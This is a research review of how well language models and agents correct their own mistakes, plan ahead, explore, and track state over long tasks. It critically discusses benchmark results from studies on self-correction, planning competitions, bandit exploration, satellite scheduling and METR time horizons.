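If the first choice is right 90% of the time, reflection helps only when f, the share of wrong choices it corrects, is more than nine times b, the share of right choices it changes to wrong ones. The required ratio rises as the model's first choices become more accurate.

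### Revising without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much earlier gains from self-correction depended on access to the right answers. In one condition, the program stopped the revisions as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

| Correct (%) | First answer | Program stops at the right answer | Model decides, after two rounds |
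|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Stopping at the right answer sets b to zero, so revision can only help. It also reveals when an answer is wrong, which narrows the options on the multiple-choice common-sense questions. Without this help, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply on common-sense questions because it switched to wrong options that seemed relevant. The GPT-4 results are less precise because they cover only 100 or 200 questions each.

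Huang, Chen and colleagues also found that part of Self-Refine's benefit came from a weak first prompt. When they put the relevant instructions into the first prompt of the sentence-writing task, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and refining it lowered the score to 75.1%. In a comparison on math problems with nine responses per problem, a debate between copies of a model answered 83.0% of the problems correctly, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

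### Checking a plan from start to finish

These results concern facts and reasoning, but a plan can fail in other ways. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle in which an early move can make a later one impossible. It also tested GPT-4 on a disguised version of Blocksworld with unfamiliar names, a graph-coloring task, and Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each of 100 problems per task.

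An outside program called VAL checked each Blocksworld plan by going through the actions in order, testing whether each was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. VAL was in effect an exact simulator, so its feedback gave GPT-4 new information.

| Solved (%) | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld | Graph coloring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4 criticizes its own answers | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
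| Verifier gives only right or wrong | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Verifier names the first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, no feedback, verifier accepts | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, no feedback, verifier accepts | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |

Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's scores on three of the four tasks. In graph coloring and disguised Blocksworld, the model rejected more than 95% of correct solutions and often replaced them with wrong ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-criticism raised its score by 15 points. Reflection without outside feedback can improve a plan if the model judges that kind of plan fairly accurately.

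Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback matters little, because fresh attempts checked by a reliable verifier improve scores by a similar amount. Most of the table supports this, but ordinary Blocksworld does not. There, telling the model its first error raised the score to 87%, far above the scores from telling it only that the plan was wrong or from allowing 15 fresh attempts. Knowing which step failed evidently helps when the plan is long.

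The verifier reports impossible actions and missed goals, but it accepts a plan that takes a needlessly long route. The experiment therefore tests only whether plans work, and it can't show whether reflection leads to better choices among working plans.

### Newer models and their own mistakes

The models in these early studies date from 2023 or before, and training has since changed how models treat their own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in an answer that the model seemed to have begun itself. The blind spot is

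1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Language models are less likely to reach the right answer after an error that seems to be their own than after the same error made by the user. The relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it seems to be its own has a blind spot of 75%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

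Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time when the error was in its own text, and adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, reached 90.8% without the extra word. Tsui attributes the difference to the text ordinary models are trained on, which rarely includes corrections. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

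However, planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed models real mistakes they had made, presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a separate session, so that the work no longer appears to be its own. The low correction rate for real mistakes suggests that this will often not be enough.

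Models can now sometimes correct themselves without feedback. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a second pass raised the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations. This is one model on one logical task, though, and the paper notes that its design doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

Agents can gain much more when someone tells them what is wrong. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 32 long projects, such as building a board game in stages. A language model playing the user listed the criteria the work had failed to meet and explained why, and the agent tried again.

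| Model | Passed by the first round (%) | Passed by the second round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

These percentages match counts out of 32, so GPT-5.2 went from 9 to 17 while DeepSeek stayed at 3. Li, Shi and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's result as a sign that the model persists in its errors despite criticism, but the numbers are too small to support strong conclusions about a single model. The benchmark has no condition in which agents try again without feedback, so some of the gains may come from having another attempt. The feedback also names the criteria that determine the score, and few real users could give such precise feedback.

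### Thinking when the agent should act

When an agent needs more information, reflecting at length can delay the action that would provide it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems and can run tests as they work. The paper defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback. An overthinking agent might plan at length without acting, issue several commands that depend on one another without waiting for results, or stop because it predicts a test's result instead of running the test.

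Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated overthinking in about 4,000 attempts by 19 models on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing whether the fixes had worked. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average, compared with 2.2 for other models. It is unclear whether overthinking caused the failures, because an agent that is already failing may be more likely to keep planning or give up.

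A high overthinking score doesn't mean that a model reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high effort, where it also solved more problems (29.1% against 21.0%). When high-effort o1 could use its built-in format for calling tools, it solved 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking may therefore have been difficulty with the action format. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole gain, since it improved o1's result on another tool-use benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

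Overthinking scores helped to choose between attempts. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score solved 27.3% of problems for $800, while a single high-effort run cost $1,400. A judge that only recognized failing attempts, without rating overthinking, might do as well.

A test on a newer model suggests that surplus reasoning can be expensive without doing much harm. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark text an agent did not need, such as repeated facts and restated plans. Deleting such text while Kimi K3 worked removed 41% to 46% of its reasoning and largely preserved performance on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks. The test measured repetition and did not examine whether the agent should have acted sooner.

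In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, a judge marked redundant reasoning for deletion. Deleting it after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%, with nine tasks going from solved to unsolved and none going the other way. Deleting it after the second or third turn had almost no effect. A first plan may guide later actions even when a judge considers parts of it redundant.

The right amount of thought also depends on the action. According to *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking before each action helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus plan better in simulated physical tasks, but made them worse at actions that required precision, such as aligning themselves with an object.

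### Training agents to turn back

Agents can learn when to reconsider a choice. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train web agents to explore, backtrack and replan within a single attempt. It reports that taking more steps improves performance, because acting gives the agent information that longer reasoning can't. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains an agent to decide at each turn whether to reason before acting.

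Such training suits tasks in which a wrong step does little harm. A coding agent can run its tests, see which fail and restore an earlier version of a file, so even a very short-sighted edit need not matter. An agent that has sent an email or placed an order can learn from the result, but the lesson helps only with the next task.

### Which mistakes the studies measured

Hardly any of this evidence isolates choices that looked good at first and turned out badly later.

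| Source | What went wrong in the test | Connection to delayed consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Wrong facts, arithmetic or common-sense answers | None, since the model takes no actions |
| Tsui | Planted math and logic errors | An error can spoil later reasoning, but the model takes no actions |
| Stechly and colleagues | In Blocksworld, impossible actions and missed goals | An early move can block a later one |
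| Shinn and colleagues | In ALFWorld, failed household tasks | Early mistakes, mixed with unknown object locations |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Failed web tasks | Wrong clicks, which the agent can often undo |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | Software and research that missed set criteria | Later stages build on earlier work |
| Cuadron and colleagues | Unsolved software problems | Actions based on untested predictions |

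Researchers could test this more directly with the myopic traps from the knowledge-graph experiments. They could force an agent into a trap, then let it reflect either before or after it sees where the path leads. Only some agents would be free to go back. Another group would go back without writing a reflection, to show whether reflection improves on a second chance alone.

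## Planning by reasoning models without an added search

Search, simulation and reflection can help only where a model plans badly without them. Until 2024, most evidence suggested that language models could hardly plan at all. Reasoning models can now plan when the rules are fully known and any working plan is good enough. It is less clear how well they handle choices with delayed consequences.

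### From five blocks to 477

Between 2022 and 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested models from GPT-3 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that none planned reliably. The problems were small. PlanBench, a test set the group published in 2023, contains Blocksworld puzzles that have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. When the names in a puzzle were disguised, the models failed almost completely, which suggested that they relied on familiar wording. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs plan.

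*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests newer models on much harder problems. Its 2026 version has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the program VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

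| Tasks solved, out of 45 per domain | Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
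| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Scorpion Maidu won one track of the 2023 competition and was the best classical planner in this test. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none. Several of the models' valid plans exceeded 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for the elevator domain.

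Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with repetitive plans. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in those domains and 25 fewer in the other six combined. With one attempt per task, the total lead of 11 could also be luck. Gemini still did about as well as programs built for planning, even though it only generates text.

In the scrambled version, random strings replaced every name. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-5 dropped to 152 solved tasks and GPT-4.1 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But its net loss was seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

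### What a valid plan does not show

These results refute the claim that a language model needs an outside search program to produce a long, correct plan. They don't show that the models looked far ahead, because a simple procedure can solve some of the domains. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This procedure moves each block at most twice and never reaches a dead end. The model has to track where the blocks are, but it doesn't have to compare possible sequences of moves.

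Short-sighted choices have worse consequences in Spanner. The agent walks along a one-way corridor to a gate where it must tighten some nuts, and it can't go back for a spanner it has passed. However, an agent that picks up every spanner it passes avoids the problem without working out how many it will need. GPT-5 and Gemini solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA, an older classical planner, solved 15.

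Sokoban is harder to solve with a fixed procedure. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. GPT-5 and Gemini each solved 15 of these tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. This gap is weak evidence that the models have more trouble with irreversible choices, because the need to keep track of a grid could also explain it. In Floortile, where a robot can't step on a painted tile, Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu with the original names but lost to it when the names were scrambled.

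Any valid plan counted as a success, however long. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding a shortest plan. The models also had all the rules and the complete starting state, unlike an agent searching a kitchen for a mug. They may have searched within their own reasoning, and Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Reasoning at that length takes far more computation than the classical planners needed, since they ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds.

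### How rewards for results can teach foresight

GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause, although the two models differ in other ways. Such training often uses reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. That reward can still change early choices, as the example of the two doors at the start of this report illustrates.

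Door A pays 3 in total and door B pays 11, most of it a step later. Suppose an agent opens B in one attempt out of ten, so its average total is 3.8. A common training rule changes the agent's parameters θ in proportion to

(R − average R) × ∇ log π(action | state),

where R is the total reward of an attempt and π is the probability that the agent gives to the action. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. An attempt through B beats the average by 7.2, so the rule makes opening B more likely. An attempt through A falls short by 0.8, so the rule makes opening A less likely. The agent comes to prefer B even though B pays less at first, and it never has to simulate what lies behind the door.

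The rule can also have the opposite effect. Averaged over many attempts, R measures an action's value if the agent keeps acting as it does now, which may be far less than Q*. If the agent completes the second step and collects the 10 behind door B only one time in ten, B is worth 2 on average and A is worth 3, so training pushes the agent toward A. Training favors B only once the agent succeeds at the second step more than one time in five, and the agent learns nothing about B if it never opens that door.

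A reasoning model's actions include the words of its reasoning. If attempts that compare both doors earn more reward, training makes such comparisons more common. Training on results can therefore improve a model's initial estimate of each action, its written lookahead, or both, so the success of the trained policy that nearly tied with FLARE in ALFWorld was hard to interpret. Such training also doesn't guarantee deep lookahead, since the reasoning models in four-in-a-row seemed to make little use of theirs.

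### Too little exploration

Learning from results works only if the agent tries the better option often enough. Schmied and colleagues measured how many options Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) tried when choosing among 10 slot-machine-like arms for 50 rounds. Even when they reasoned before each choice, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best arm they had found.

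The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this and chose the best action it had already tried.

In another test, Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to use a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound). The rule adds a bonus to the average payoff of arms the agent has rarely tried, much like the formula that divides FLARE's simulations among links. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. But in those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and the best arm it had already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

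Reinforcement learning reduced the problem but did not remove it. After 30,000 training updates, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the arms. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried arm the model chose raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. A simpler method, in which the program made the model try every arm once at the start, worked better than any other exploration method in the study. It brought the largest model close to UCB's performance without any training, so that model's main weakness was gathering information rather than using it.

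Tic-tac-toe is more relevant to delayed consequences, because a move can allow the opponent to win later. Schmied and colleagues scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. Training raised the smallest model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0 against an opponent that played optimally using Monte Carlo tree search. This suggests that a small model can learn to avoid losing moves without an added search. However, tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so the model may have learned good replies to many of them individually. The model also needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to play well.

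All these models are small and date from 2024. The newest reasoning models may explore more, but this study can't show it.

### Losing track of the state

An agent can choose a sensible plan and still fail because it loses track of what its actions have done. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that this limits reasoning models to a few dozen steps. In their main puzzle, a model must put 8, 12 or 16 items into a required order by swapping neighbors. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

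Across twelve models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Guo and colleagues describe the decline with a chance of error that grows at each step. The probability of getting all of d steps right is at most about

exp(−ε₀d − cd²/2),

where ε₀ is the initial error rate and c is how much it grows per step. For GPT-4o, they fitted values of 0.02 and 0.001. This gives 78% at ten steps, 50% at 22 and 35% at 30, close to the measured accuracies.

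Greedy selection is optimal here because any swap that puts two neighbors into the required order brings the puzzle exactly one step closer to its solution. These failures therefore come from misapplying a swap, losing track of the order or stopping early, not from short-sightedness. In the failed attempts that Guo and colleagues examined, the most common error was mixing up parts of the state.

On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% with a search program. This comparison favors the program because the program solves the whole puzzle, and the model only has to pass it the problem and copy the answer.

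Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the Transformer architecture, but their evidence is weak. They trained one model, with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 correct solutions and saw a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on the deeper puzzles. A larger model or more data might have produced a larger gain. Their formula relating the limit to model size is based on only four models, and they acknowledge that parameter count alone fits at least as well. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so their limits may be higher.

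The long plans in the competition tasks are hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling of about 30 steps. Even if a model's error rate stayed at 2% per step, it would complete 200 steps without a mistake less than 2% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.35%. But some steps are easier to track than others. Moving an elevator changes one fact, while a swap alters an order that the model must remember in full. The limit probably depends on the model and the task at least as much as on the number of steps.

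How many dependent steps a model can complete also depends on what it can reread. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had the open model gpt-oss calculate MD5, a standard code for checking files, through a long series of tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The most important factor was whether the program kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Copying that reasoning into the model's visible messages didn't work as well as leaving it in the channel reserved for reasoning. Some services discard that channel between turns, so the same model can appear to manage far fewer steps on one service than on another.

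Other studies examine how models keep track of changes internally. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models reading about objects being moved combine the relevant changes only at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of the world as they read. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained several types of network directly on state-tracking problems. Even on a relatively simple class of problems, transformers failed on sequences longer than those in training, while networks with recurrent parts, which carry a state from token to token, succeeded. These results support the idea that the transformer architecture makes tracking difficult, but they do not establish a limit for models that write out each state.

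*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) estimates how often a model correctly tracks the state through one more step. The strongest models tested did so about 93% of the time. At that rate, they would have about an even chance of making an error within nine or ten steps. The test included no reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about current reasoning models.

### Recognizing what can no longer happen

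To avoid a trap, an agent has to recognize that an action puts the goal out of reach. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that this ability is separate from predicting an action's immediate effects. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems.

Their analysis borrows a method from educational testing, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from patterns of right and wrong answers. The version that fitted best on two standard measures gives each model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

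σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the model answers correctly 27% of the time, and raising the first to 0.99 adds less than three percentage points.

Larger models and those using written reasoning were better at questions such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. They were barely better at working out what can ever become true and what every successful plan must pass through. For seven of eight models, having an agent record unexplored states and dead ends in files, as a search program would, didn't raise overall accuracy above that of ordinary reasoning.

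Huang, Zhang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 27B different kinds of help with questions of the second type.

| Correct answers (%) | Ordinary reasoning | Given the results of a full search | Writes its own search program | Reflexion-style memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can become true | 56.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 63.1 |
| Which facts every plan passes through | 53.8 | 52.3 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
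| Which actions can become possible | 6.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

They conclude that the model can use the results of a search but can't carry one out. The first row supports this, but the second doesn't, because the search results didn't help and the general-purpose memory raised accuracy by more than 11 points. The model's own programs usually failed because they described the problem incorrectly. Whenever a program listed the possible states correctly, the model's answer was right.

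Poor judgment of what remains possible would explain why an agent gets trapped even when it predicts each step well. But the study includes no model as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and answering questions about a puzzle is different from solving it. For example, a model can solve every Spanner task by following a good rule without being able to list which states it can reach.

### Whole plans and next steps

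Many agents plan from instructions in ordinary language, where no program can verify every step. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 such cases. Depending on the case, a model either wrote a complete plan with all its tool calls or read a record of a partly finished task and predicted the next one to three actions. A language model graded the answers.

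| Correct (%) | Complete plan | Next one to three actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 |

Every model was better at predicting the next few actions than at writing a complete plan, and accuracy fell as the number of actions to predict rose from one to three. Sun and colleagues interpret this drop as weak look-ahead consistency, but a longer answer also has more chances to contain a mistake, even if the model isn't short-sighted. GPT-5's narrow gap between the two tasks suggests that the strongest models no longer find complete plans much harder to write.

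Complete plans were more fragile in other ways. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list, GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 22.0 points on complete plans and by 6.7 points on next actions. Some tasks were impossible from the start, so the right response was to refuse them rather than start and fail later. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the tasks that lacked a necessary tool.

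When InternVL3.5 241B, an open model, criticized and revised its own work using a list of common errors, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 51.3% on complete plans but fell from 79.3% to 72.0% on next actions. A complete plan gives a model more to check by rereading, while most of the next actions were already right, so revision had more correct answers it could make wrong.

### Scheduling satellites

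*AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of delayed consequences. Its agents schedule satellites over four simulated days. Every photograph takes up storage, which a satellite can free only by sending data to a ground station. A schedule that keeps choosing photographs over transmissions looks productive until the storage is full.

In one task, the satellites had to photograph some places a set number of times and revisit others as often as possible.

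| Scheduler | Required photographs taken (%) | Average gap between visits (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 32 | 42.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 100 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29 | 38.6 |

The greedy program, which always added the action with the highest score, gave transmissions a low priority and ran out of storage. Qwen3 Coder had similar trouble. Claude took every required photograph, although simulated annealing achieved shorter gaps. That method repeatedly changes a whole schedule, keeping every improvement and sometimes accepting a worse schedule to avoid getting stuck. Short-sighted scheduling is a risk in this task, but not every language model runs into it.

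Another task required two photographs of the same place from suitable angles. The greedy program chose each photograph separately and never completed a pair. The agents completed 3% to 18% of the pairs, and the successful agents wrote scripts to find two matching opportunities and scheduled both together. Simulated annealing also completed none, so the greedy program's failure can't be entirely due to a lack of lookahead. Wang, Chen and colleagues tuned neither program carefully and gave each only about 20 minutes.

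Many of the agents' other failures came from acting before gathering information. When they had to photograph large regions in strips, they usually chose the strips without checking the satellites' paths. The researchers reran one case with Claude in a mode that requires a plan before any action, and added a hint to think about how to divide the region. Coverage rose from 0% to 8%, though Claude still relied on what it knew about orbits instead of looking up the actual paths. The hint may have helped as much as the planning, and a single case is weak evidence.

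The agents could write and run their own programs, so the test did not measure unaided reasoning. The test covered only five cases per task and mostly used smaller, cheaper models. Wang, Chen and colleagues expect stronger models to do better.

### Tasks that take people many hours

Models have improved greatly since those tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimates for software tasks, which were about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have since kept improving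 rapidly at work relevant to AI research. METR's tests now include tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon finishes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, which it could hardly do if its early choices regularly ruined its later work. But it doesn't have to plan 12 hours ahead. A long programming job consists of many small decisions, and tests reveal a large share of the mistakes soon after they happen. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can complete the job if it notices its errors early and can undo them. The time horizon therefore doesn't isolate short-sightedness, whether the model succeeds or fails.

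The figures for long tasks are also imprecise. Cotra points out that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap partly reflects the fact that the forecasts extrapolate from other benchmark scores, but it also suggests that success on well-defined tasks carries over only partly to everyday research work.

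The newer METR tests also include work that depends on judgment. In one test described by Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The article points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Training on results can teach a model about delayed consequences only if those results arrive and someone can score them before training ends.
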